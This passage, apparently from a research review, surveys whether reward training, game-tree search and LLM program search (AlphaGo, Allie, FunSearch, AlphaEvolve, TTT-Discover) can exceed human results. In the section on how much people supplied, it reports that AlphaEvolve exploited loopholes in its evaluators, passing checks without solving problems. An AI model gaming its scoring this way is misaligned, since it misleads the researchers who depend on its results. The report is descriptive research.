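Other results on combining skills are mixed. Qu describes 2025 experiments in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model functions f and g separately, then used reward training to teach it to compute f(g(x)). *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with this. Reward training extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer chains, but achieved nothing if the model had seen no combined examples. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reward training, it solved puzzles with more numbers and found forms of solution that it hadn't met in training. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that gains on separate mathematical skills often failed to carry over to problems that needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that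 required a new kind of strategy. Qu's results suggest that these findings differ partly because some models could already produce an occasional complete solution and others couldn't.

Reward training may have more room to expand what a model can solve when tasks are long and involve many actions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that act, see the result and act again, for example by running code and correcting it. The reward-trained models kept their lead as the number of attempts grew, yet their individual actions were no better on average. In the same programming situation, the trained model chose the better action only 46.8% of the time. This rose to 67.3% after the researchers inserted a mistake, so much of the trained model's advantage came from recovering from mistakes.

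The chance of finishing a long task is very sensitive to the chance of avoiding or repairing a mistake at each turn. In a 20-turn task, an agent that does this with probability 0.6 finishes about once in 27,000 attempts, while raising the probability to 0.8 brings that to about once in 87. Zhu and colleagues found that the base model assigned fairly ordinary probabilities to the trained model's single actions, but that whole successful runs were less probable under the base model by a factor of around 10⁹⁹. That factor applies to the exact wording of a run, including the model's written reasoning. The base model might finish the task with different wording, so its chance of success could be far higher than the factor suggests.

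### Starting models and known answers

As in the sharpening studies, people already knew the answers to most of these problems. High coverage on them shows that a model can reach solutions it rarely gives, but not that its distribution contains solutions beyond human ability. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion weights in the comparisons by Yue, Wu, Wen and their colleagues, so the results may not hold for leading systems, which are presumably much larger.

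In these studies, a "base" model is often just the model from which reward training began. Yue and colleagues used models fresh from predictive training for their mathematics tests, but one of their programming comparisons, like ProRL, started from a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. This practice, called distillation, can itself extend coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model with 7 billion weights solved more problems than its original base model at every number of samples they tried. R1 had already had reward training, so a model that imitates it has learned from more than human work. The 48 gains and 175 losses therefore don't show how far ProRL's training would have taken a model that had learned only from people.

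## Tree search guided by policies that imitate human players

In board games, a computer can work out the exact position after any move, so a search can evaluate a line of play after each move instead of only at the end. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined this kind of search with a network that imitated human players. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, and the world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

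### AlphaGo's networks

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they trained four components for the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui.

| Component | What it learned from | Role during a game |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server | Suggests moves |
| Rollout policy | Human games on another server | Plays quickly to the end of the game |
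| Self-play policy | Started as a copy of the policy network, then had reward training in over a million games against earlier versions of itself | None |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the self-play policy finished against itself | Estimates who is winning |

AlphaGo's most accurate policy network predicted 57% of the human moves in a test set, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The rollout policy predicted only 24.2% because it used small patterns of stones, but it selected a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. The self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network it started from. AlphaGo still used the human-trained network to suggest moves in the match, and used the self-play policy only to generate training games for the value network.

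### How the search works

The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest score at every step, until it reaches the edge of the tree. The score is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that took this move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the move's prior, the probability that the human-trained policy network gives it. N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant that sets the weight given to the priors.

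At a leaf of the tree, AlphaGo estimates who is winning in two ways. The value network gives a number v between −1 and 1. In a rollout, the rollout policy plays for both sides to the end of the game, and the result z is 1 or −1. AlphaGo averages v and z, uses the average to update Q for every move on the path, and starts the next simulation. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

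The search therefore begins with moves that people are likely to play. Each visit to a move lowers its bonus, so the simulation results gradually count for more than the prior. With unlimited simulations, the search would converge on perfect play, provided every move had a prior above zero. But Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and games last about 150 turns, which allows roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences. No computer can search more than a tiny fraction of them, so the prior has a large effect on what the search finds.

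### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line, which is unusual so early in a game. According to Envisioning's online reference article *Move 37*, professional commentators first assumed it was a mistake. The policy network reportedly gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, a figure that comes from secondary accounts such as Envisioning's because DeepMind published its paper before the match. A random choice among the roughly 325 empty points would have picked the move about 30 times as often, so the human-trained policy made it harder to find.

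To see how long the search might take to try such a move, suppose c is 5, as in the Fan Hui match. The leading move has a prior of 0.5 and an average result of 0.10, which corresponds to winning 55% of the time. The rare move has a prior of 0.0001, and unvisited moves have a Q of 0. If nearly all N visits so far have gone to the leading move, the scores are approximately

leading move: 0.10 + 2.5/√N

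rare move: 0.0005 × √N

After 10,000 visits, the leading move scores 0.125 and the rare move 0.05. The scores become equal at about 50,000 visits, and the search then tries the rare move for the first time. If its results average 0.30, the search keeps choosing it, and after another 50,000 visits it has more visits than the move that led before. AlphaGo's rollouts ran at about 1,000 per second on each processor thread, so 40 threads could do all this in two or three seconds.

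If the prior were 100 times smaller, the search would first try the move after about 400 million visits, or nearly three hours at the same speed. For very small priors, the number of visits is close to (0.10/(cP))², so a prior 100 times smaller needs up to 10,000 times as many visits (about 8,000 times in this example). Plain sampling would produce a one-in-a-million move after a million draws on average. The search takes longer to reach it because it concentrates on moves that already look good, but it can then measure how good the move is.

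These numbers are illustrative. If the leading move's average result were −0.10 instead of 0.10, the search would try the rare move after about 500 visits. If the program counted unvisited moves as losses, the first try would take nearly 5 million visits. Programs differ in how they score unvisited moves, and *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* notes that developers have often left this setting undocumented. AlphaGo applied a temperature of 0.67 to its priors. By the usual formula, this would cut a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million before rescaling, but the AlphaGo paper's notation could instead mean an exponent of 0.67, which would raise the prior to about 1 in 500.

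The imitation prior gave Move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the move was in the tail of that prior, not outside its support, although Envisioning's article concludes that AlphaGo had left the distribution of human strategies. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low prior, and points out that Q came partly from rollouts and partly from the value network, which had learned from self-play. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that a search can find a useful move far out in the tail, but it does little to show that human data alone would have been enough to recognise that move.

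### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and played the resulting versions against one another and other programs, with 5 seconds per move. On their rating scale, Fan Hui is rated 2908 and Crazy Stone, the strongest other program in the tournament, is rated 1929. Versions without the policy network took their priors from a simpler policy based on patterns of stones.

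| Policy network | How the search judged positions | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Yes | Rollouts only | 2416 |
| Yes | Value network only | 2177 |
| No | Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| No | Value network only | 1655 |
| No | Rollouts only | 1457 |
| Yes | No search | 1517 |

The version with the policy network and rollouts used no self-play data. Its rating was about 900 points higher than that of the policy network without search, and it won 96% of the games between them. So search can greatly improve an imitator when the policies that suggest moves and play out the rollouts are both trained on human games. The additional information comes from the rules of Go, which determine the position after each move and the winner at the end.

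It is less clear whether this version surpassed the players it imitated. Those players ranked from 6 to 9 dan on KGS, and a difference of one dan corresponds to roughly 230 points. Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS, and Pachi, a weaker program, had reached 2 dan. Judging by these two programs, the policy network without search would rank at 3 or 4 dan, below the weakest players it imitated, and the version with rollouts at 7 or 8 dan, within their range. These estimates are rough because the versions of Crazy Stone and Pachi that earned those ranks may have differed from the ones in the tournament.

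Adding the value network raised the rating by another 474 points, to about Fan Hui's level. AlphaGo's professional strength on a single machine therefore depended on self-play as well as human data. A version running on many machines, rated 3140, won the formal match. Nobody reported how strong that version would have been without the value network.

The researchers first tried to train a value network on the results of human games, but it memorised them. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the 30 million positions from 160,000 games provided far fewer than 30 million independent examples. Taking each position from a different self-play game nearly closed the gap, with errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The researchers also built a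 value function from the human-trained policy's play, but the one based on the stronger self-play policy worked better in AlphaGo.

However, the human-trained policy was better at suggesting moves than the self-play policy, even though it lost most of the games between them. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a variety of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one. They don't report the size of the difference or test this explanation, but it fits the search rule. If reward training cut the prior of a good alternative from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the leading move were the same as in the earlier example, the search would first try the alternative after about 3,300 visits instead of 11. Reward training can similarly make some solutions that language models rarely find even rarer.

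A more accurate imitator can also make the search worse if it is slow. Averaging a larger network's predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0%. Without search, this network won 69% of its games against the one AlphaGo used, but with search it won only 5%, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long, leaving time for far fewer simulations.

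### Keeping the search close to human play

Search can make a program both stronger and better at predicting human moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues added a search of only 50 simulations per move to networks trained on human games. For chess they used the Maia networks, and for Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The networks that estimated who was winning were also trained on human games, so these experiments avoid AlphaGo's mixture of human and self-play data.

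The experiments varied the constant c in the search rule. A large c keeps the search near the moves people would play, while a small c gives more weight to the estimated results. The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the human move, and how often the version with search beat the one without it.

| c | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: games won | Go: human moves matched | Go: games won |
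|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

In chess, adding search to Maia 1900 with c set to 2 won 88% of games against Maia 1900 alone, a gain of about 350 rating points, and matched slightly more human moves. Removing random mistakes doesn't explain the gain in strength, since search still won 86.1% when both versions played at a temperature of 0.3. Search probably improves the predictions because strong players plan ahead. The improvement in prediction was larger for stronger players and tended to be larger in slower games, where people have more time to think. But Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people, so the win rates show an improvement only over the imitator,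 not over the people it imitated.

The search rule keeps play near the human policy through a trade-off. Let τ be the human policy and π the share of visits that the search gives each move. After N simulations, π approximately maximises

Σₐ Q(a) π(a) − λ KL(τ ‖ π), where λ ≈ c/√N

Here λ is the weight on the KL distance between the two policies. With c at 2, λ is about 0.29 after 50 simulations and 0.009 after 50,000. The same value of c that keeps a short search close to human play therefore has little effect on a long one.

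This measure of distance also does little to discourage very rare moves. If the search raises a move's probability to 90% and shrinks all the others in proportion, the KL term is about 2.3 whether the move started at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The reversed form, KL(π ‖ τ), penalises the rarer move more, giving 8.0 in the first case and 12.1 in the second. Jacob and colleagues used the reversed form in another game and found that the choice made little difference for their purposes. The choice might matter more to someone who wants to rule out moves that people would almost never make.

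### Allie

Allie is a chess program that learned only from human games and has played against people. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes its training on 91 million fast games from Lichess. Allie predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it and who will win. Its input includes both players' ratings, so it can imitate a player of a chosen strength.

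One version of Allie runs 50 simulations on every move. An adaptive version also averages 50, but sets the number for each move in proportion to the predicted thinking time, so it searches further in positions where a person would stop to think. These and other versions played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table gives each version's rating, estimated from its results against weak and strong players.

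| System | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling at a temperature of 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, most likely move of a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 simulations on every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

Sharpening Allie by choosing the most likely move of a 2500-rated player added 124 rating points against strong opponents, while adaptive search added 392. Adaptive and ordinary search both matched human moves 55.9% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search. Adaptive search's 210-point advantage over ordinary search is less certain, because each system would have played fewer than 200 games in each 200-point rating group if the games were split evenly.

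Allie estimated who would win about as accurately as Stockfish did after searching a million positions, though Allie also knew the players' ratings, which help to predict results. Still, Allie did much better than DeepMind's value network trained on human games, probably because Allie learned from more than 500 times as many games.

A rating of 2500 is above that of 99.6% of Lichess players, and the researchers describe it as grandmaster level. Allie's adaptive search was meant to match its opponents' strength, not to play as well as possible. Its training games also covered a wide range of ratings and very likely included players above 2528. The experiment therefore shows that search can raise an imitator to the level of very strong players it learned from, but it doesn't test whether the imitator could beat the best of them.

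The match rate is also a weak test of whether every move is human-like. If a program replaced one move in 100 with something no person would consider, its match rate would fall by at most one percentage point. Players who tried Allie often complained about blunders late in the game, even though its predictions of human moves were most accurate there. They knew they were playing a program, which may have affected their opinions.

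### Programs that learn from self-play

DeepMind's later programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from self-play without human games. Jacob and colleagues describe AlphaZero's play as superhuman but often hard for people to understand. They also tested KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learns from self-play. Three of its networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of professionals' moves, compared with 57.8% for the network trained to imitate professionals. A Go program therefore doesn't have to imitate or resemble human players to be superhuman.

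In July 2024, KataGo's developers added a network trained to predict human moves, described in KataGo's *Extra Networks*. According to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, it can imitate players of a chosen rank, or professionals from a chosen year back to 1800. Users can also steer KataGo's analysis towards sequences that people would play. They can therefore combine this network's suggestions with an evaluator trained by self-play, as AlphaGo did. Little experimentation had been done, according to the KataGo release notes, so the release isn't evidence of how strong such a combination is.

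The network doesn't imitate humans perfectly either. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, Hsueh and Ikeda report that adjusting each move's probability according to its distance from the previous move made the play more human-like.

### Why games are a favourable case

AlphaGo's search benefited from Go's exact rules. Its rollout policy predicted only a quarter of human moves, but it was still useful for evaluating positions because it could finish thousands of games per second and the rules determined the winner of each one. Someone looking for a better medical treatment or economic policy can't test each option thousands of times before choosing. A simulator might help, but if it contains errors, a search may find plans that work only in the simulator.

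Go also has at most 361 board points to choose from on each move, so a search has time to try moves to which its human-trained policy gives very low probability. A language model may have 100,000 possible tokens at each step, and a single token is often too short to judge. Even in Go, the benefit of more computing eventually shrinks. With 2 seconds per move, increasing the number of search threads from 1 to 40 on one machine raised AlphaGo's rating from 2203 to 2890. On the largest network of machines, going from 176 to 280 graphics processors raised it by only 28 points.

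Exact rules are less helpful when a good result depends on how other people will behave. Jacob and colleagues tested this in a version of Diplomacy without conversation, where seven players form and break alliances and all move at once. Their search considered up to 30 likely actions for each player. Each program played against six copies of the human imitator, so an equal share of the score was 14.3%. A search with no penalty for departing from human play scored 46.5%, while one with a small penalty scored 52.7% and predicted human moves better. A larger penalty reduced the score to 21.1%, but the program then predicted human moves as well as the imitator did. The small penalty may have helped because the opponents imitated people, so a search that strayed too far from human play would have mispredicted their moves.

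## Searching for programs that beat the best known results

In some areas of mathematics, as in Go, a computer can score every attempt exactly. If the task is to build a large set of points that obeys a rule, a language model can write a program that builds one, and an evaluator can run the program, check that the points obey the rule and count them. The best published result serves as the human baseline. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, beat several published records this way.

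### How FunSearch works

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set in n dimensions is a collection of n-digit vectors, with each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In two dimensions, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 02 would spoil it, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 0 in the first position and 3 in the second. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only for up to six dimensions. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions contained 496 vectors.

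The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It ranks all 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors by a priority score, then goes down the list and keeps each vector unless it would break the rule with two already kept. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns the scores. This function initially gives every vector a 0. If the program then takes the vectors in numerical order, it keeps exactly the 2⁸ = 256 vectors containing only 0s and 1s.

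FunSearch improves the function by repeating four steps:

1. It picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the opening line of a new version.
3. The language model writes the rest of the new version.
4. The evaluator runs it. If it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, FunSearch discards it. Otherwise the function goes into the database with its score.

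FunSearch divides its database into separate groups so that one early success doesn't take over the search. Every four hours, it deletes the half of the groups whose best functions score lowest and restarts each from the best function in a surviving group. The language model's weights never change, but its prompts improve, so it samples from a different part of its distribution as the search goes on.

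FunSearch matched the best known cap set sizes in dimensions three to seven and found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension eight. Each result in the paper took on the order of a million samples, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. If every run used about a million samples, that is about one success per 35 million samples.

Mathematicians are more interested in how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n. For large n, its size is roughly Cⁿ, and earlier work had shown that C lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. The set of 512 doesn't raise the lower bound, since 512^(1/8) is about 2.181. FunSearch raised it to 2.2184 by finding an admissible set, which is a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the code that produced this set, and restricting the search to sets with the same symmetry raised the bound to 2.2202. This was the largest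 improvement in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the upper bound.

The cap set records are a fairly demanding baseline, because mathematicians had raised the lower bound in 1994, 2004 and 2022. FunSearch's other main result, in online bin packing, has a weaker baseline. The task is to pack items into as few bins as possible, placing each item before seeing the next. On problems with 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used only 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for "best fit", which puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. But FunSearch had tuned its rule to items drawn from the same statistical distribution as the test, while best fit is a general rule of thumb.

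### What the language model contributed

The researchers removed parts of FunSearch and ran each version five times on a search for one particular admissible set of 3,003 vectors.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier function in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One group of functions instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| The same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
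| No human-written outer program | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to separate the first three versions, but the last two also produced much smaller sets on average. Using the same prompt every time amounts to plain repeated sampling, which was not enough for this model and problem because the search needed feedback between rounds.

Another experiment replaced the language model with random changes to the code, such as inserting an operation or swapping a constant. The researchers designed these changes by hand, with FunSearch's best programs in mind. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of the full set. So the evaluator and the other parts of FunSearch couldn't produce the result without the language model's knowledge of how people write code.

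FunSearch used Codey, a Google model trained on text and a large amount of code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't mention any reward training, though a commercial model may have had some. They repeated the search with StarCoder, an open model trained to predict code. This search never found the full set, but its partial sets still improved on the best earlier lower bound for C. This is the most direct evidence so far that selection from an imitation prior can beat the best published human result, though people wrote the outer program and had already restricted the search to symmetric sets.

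In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. He points out that the model is given two short functions and has to write another like them, a million times, so a superhuman mathematician in its place would have no opportunity to use its abilities. He concludes that FunSearch's success indicates nothing about the model's mathematical knowledge or reasoning.

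Davis slightly overstates it when he says that nobody tells the model what problem it is working on. The sample prompt in the paper begins with the description "Finds large cap sets" and labels each function as an improved version of the last. But the prompt leaves out the outer program and the evaluator, and the researchers think the model made little use of the context. They describe the model as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. If they and Davis are right, selection contributed even more to the record result, because the model's suggestions were shallow.

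One of the researchers also gave Davis figures for FunSearch's best run. They show that the language model helped quickly but the last part of the search was slow.

| Calls to the language model | Vectors missing from the full set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 |

The version with random changes needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 vectors. FunSearch got closer than that in 840 calls, but then spent about 95% of its calls on the last 75 vectors.

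Davis thought the technique would remain niche, and he asked whether the researchers had tried it on other problems and left out the failures. Research on FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, partly addresses both points.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It also gives the model much more context, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. FunSearch gained nothing from larger language models, but AlphaEvolve does better with stronger ones. The Gemini models it uses have had reward training, so its results are weaker evidence of what an imitation prior can do by itself.

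In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They set out to report every problem they tried, even briefly. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. The list includes solved problems, where no improvement is possible, so these proportions don't measure its success rate against human mathematicians.

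For most of the problems, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that search for an object rather than build one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and may try millions of candidates. The language model only has to write a good search program, which can be quite similar to optimisation code that people have written before. That program can then find a winning object that the model would be very unlikely to write down itself.

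Some of the new records are small. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians look for the smallest one in a finite space. In three dimensions, with p points along each axis, the best earlier construction had a size of

p³/4 + 7p²/8 + a term of order p

For about half of all primes p, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. In four and five dimensions, it again matched the two largest terms and refined the smaller ones, which were not the earlier paper's focus. The four-dimensional construction was close to the published one, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper.

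Another record was for an autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how flat a function can be after it is combined with itself in a certain way. The best published bound was 1.50992, where lower is better, and AlphaEvolve could beat it with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model. Georgiev and colleagues accept that human experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with ordinary computing methods. They think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to work out, and they don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

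### How much people supplied

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. In one experiment, they asked for small Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, in a two-dimensional space of q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. Then they told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, and it eventually found several ways to do so. For q = 101², q^(3/2) is about a million and q log q is about 94,000. The hint was only that a better construction existed, which a researcher working on an open problem doesn't know.

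In higher dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction of a Nikodym set was promising but too complicated to analyse. Mathematicians simplified it by hand and obtained a better construction that beat the previous record, so they and the software share credit for the result.

People also had to repair the evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator checks it only at multiples of 0.01. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. AlphaEvolve exploited such gaps, as well as mistakes by cheap language models in some evaluators. A search that tries thousands of programs is likely to find a gap if exploiting it scores higher than valid solutions do. When the result is an explicit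 object, mathematicians can still catch the error by checking the object more strictly afterwards.

### Simple methods with the same budget

AlphaEvolve has many components, and a record doesn't show which were necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The first method sends a language model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. The second works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 for each of nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper.

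Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so another run could easily have reversed some of these results. But both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming tasks that require a good approximate solution to a hard optimisation problem.

Matching ShinkaEvolve for $20 does not necessarily set a record, so the table also lists the best human results from before AlphaEvolve for four of the problems.

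| Problem | Better | Best human | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5097 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.38093 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |

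With a $20 budget, both simple methods beat the human result on only one of these four problems, and ShinkaEvolve beat it on two. AlphaEvolve beat it on all four, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Its lead was largest on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where it reached 593, compared with 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. An elaborate search may therefore still be worthwhile on hard problems when the budget is large, but this comparison didn't test large budgets.

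Independent sampling did much better here than in the FunSearch experiment, where using the same prompt every time failed. A likely reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro can write a complete optimisation program in one attempt, which then does much of the searching that FunSearch had to do between prompts.

The choice of search space made a bigger difference. For the uncertainty inequality, Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimise. With the same budget, all three methods then improved their result from 0.3521 to 0.3482. The original search had improved the human record by 0.0002, and the new formulation added another 0.0039, about 20 times as much. People designed both formulations, and none of the systems could change the one it was given, so the formulation limited what any of them could find.

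Hints in the prompt also matter. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes the best known total and advice to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and to use particular optimisation software. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little such knowledge. Three runs each are too few for a reliable estimate, but the results fit the experience of Georgiev and colleagues with expert advice.

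Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches with a noisy evaluator, on the task of designing a sequence of calls to a small language model to answer questions from the AIME mathematics competition. The designs that the searches chose lost more than 10 points of accuracy on new questions, and all did worse than a simple majority vote that a person had set up. The new questions were probably harder, but the majority vote lost only about 5 points. Selecting on noisy scores partly selects for luck. If 50 equally good designs have scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score will on average be nearly 7 points too high. Exact evaluators, like the one for cap sets, don't have this problem.

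### Training a model on the problem itself

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve learn from their attempts only through the prompt. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) also changed the model's weights during the search. Their method, TTT-Discover, applies reward training to a single problem. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that had already had more general reward training. A run takes 50 steps and costs about $500. In each step, the model writes 512 solutions, the evaluator scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

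Ordinary reward training raises the average score, but a search for a record needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the score of a solution, E is the average over the model's solutions and β controls how much the best ones count. Suppose a cautious strategy always scores 1, while a risky one scores 3 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. The risky strategy's average is only 0.03. With β = 1, the formula gives 1 for the cautious strategy and 0.17 for the risky one. With β = 5, it gives 5 and 10.4, so the training favours the risky strategy.

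TTT-Discover also chooses which earlier solution to build on, with a version of AlphaGo's search rule. It uses the best result that has come from a solution, whereas AlphaGo used the average result that followed from a move.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared this with 25,600 independent samples from the same model with its weights frozen, the same number as in the 50 training steps.

| Task | Better | Best human | Frozen model | Trained model |
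|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics processor program, time in microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder production planning contest, millions of points | Higher | 847.7 | 772.4 | 848.4 |
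| Removing noise from cell data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The trained model did better on every task, but the frozen model still beat the best human result on two of the three mathematics problems, and on Erdős' problem it beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. So even sampling with no feedback between attempts can set a mathematical record when the model is strong and the evaluator is exact. However, the frozen model came from reward training, so this isn't evidence about a prior learned only from human text.

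Erdős' problem is to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. A solution is a graph made of flat steps, from which the evaluator calculates a bound. The best human solution had 51 steps, AlphaEvolve's had 95 and TTT-Discover's had 600. More steps allow finer adjustment, so the human record may partly reflect how much computing people had used on the problem. The trained model improved the human bound by about 0.013%.

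The frozen model did far worse on the graphics processor task, where its program took almost four times as long as the best human one. A separate test on this task shows which parts of TTT-Discover mattered.

| Method | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Frozen model, independent attempts | 5,352 |
| Trained model, independent attempts | 5,274 |
| Frozen model, building on earlier solutions | 2,061 |
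| Trained model, building on earlier solutions | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions brought most of the improvement, and training alone brought very little. Only combining the two beat the best human time of 1,371. Each row shows a single run, and the researchers say that further tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with the same frozen model and the same number of samples. It did better than independent sampling on both autocorrelation inequalities but worse on Erdős' problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve, because its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish an answer.

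The organisers of the graphics processor competition reviewed the winning program and said that its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, but better executed. This suggests that a search can beat every human competitor using ideas that people already use. An outside biologist cautioned that a better score on the cell data may not lead to better biological insights. That score is only a proxy for what researchers want to know, whereas a valid bound in mathematics is itself the result.

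All these methods need a score that shows partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving for this reason, and TTT-Discover can't yet handle problems where an answer is simply right or wrong. Reasoning models have taken a different approach to proving open problems, which the next section covers.

### A small trained model and a large frozen one

*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) is a follow-up to TTT-Discover. The team trained only a small model, with 8 or 14 billion weights, to suggest changes, described in words. A much larger frozen model, GLM-5.2, turned each suggestion into a program. A run evaluated about 3,840 programs, compared with 25,600 for TTT-Discover.

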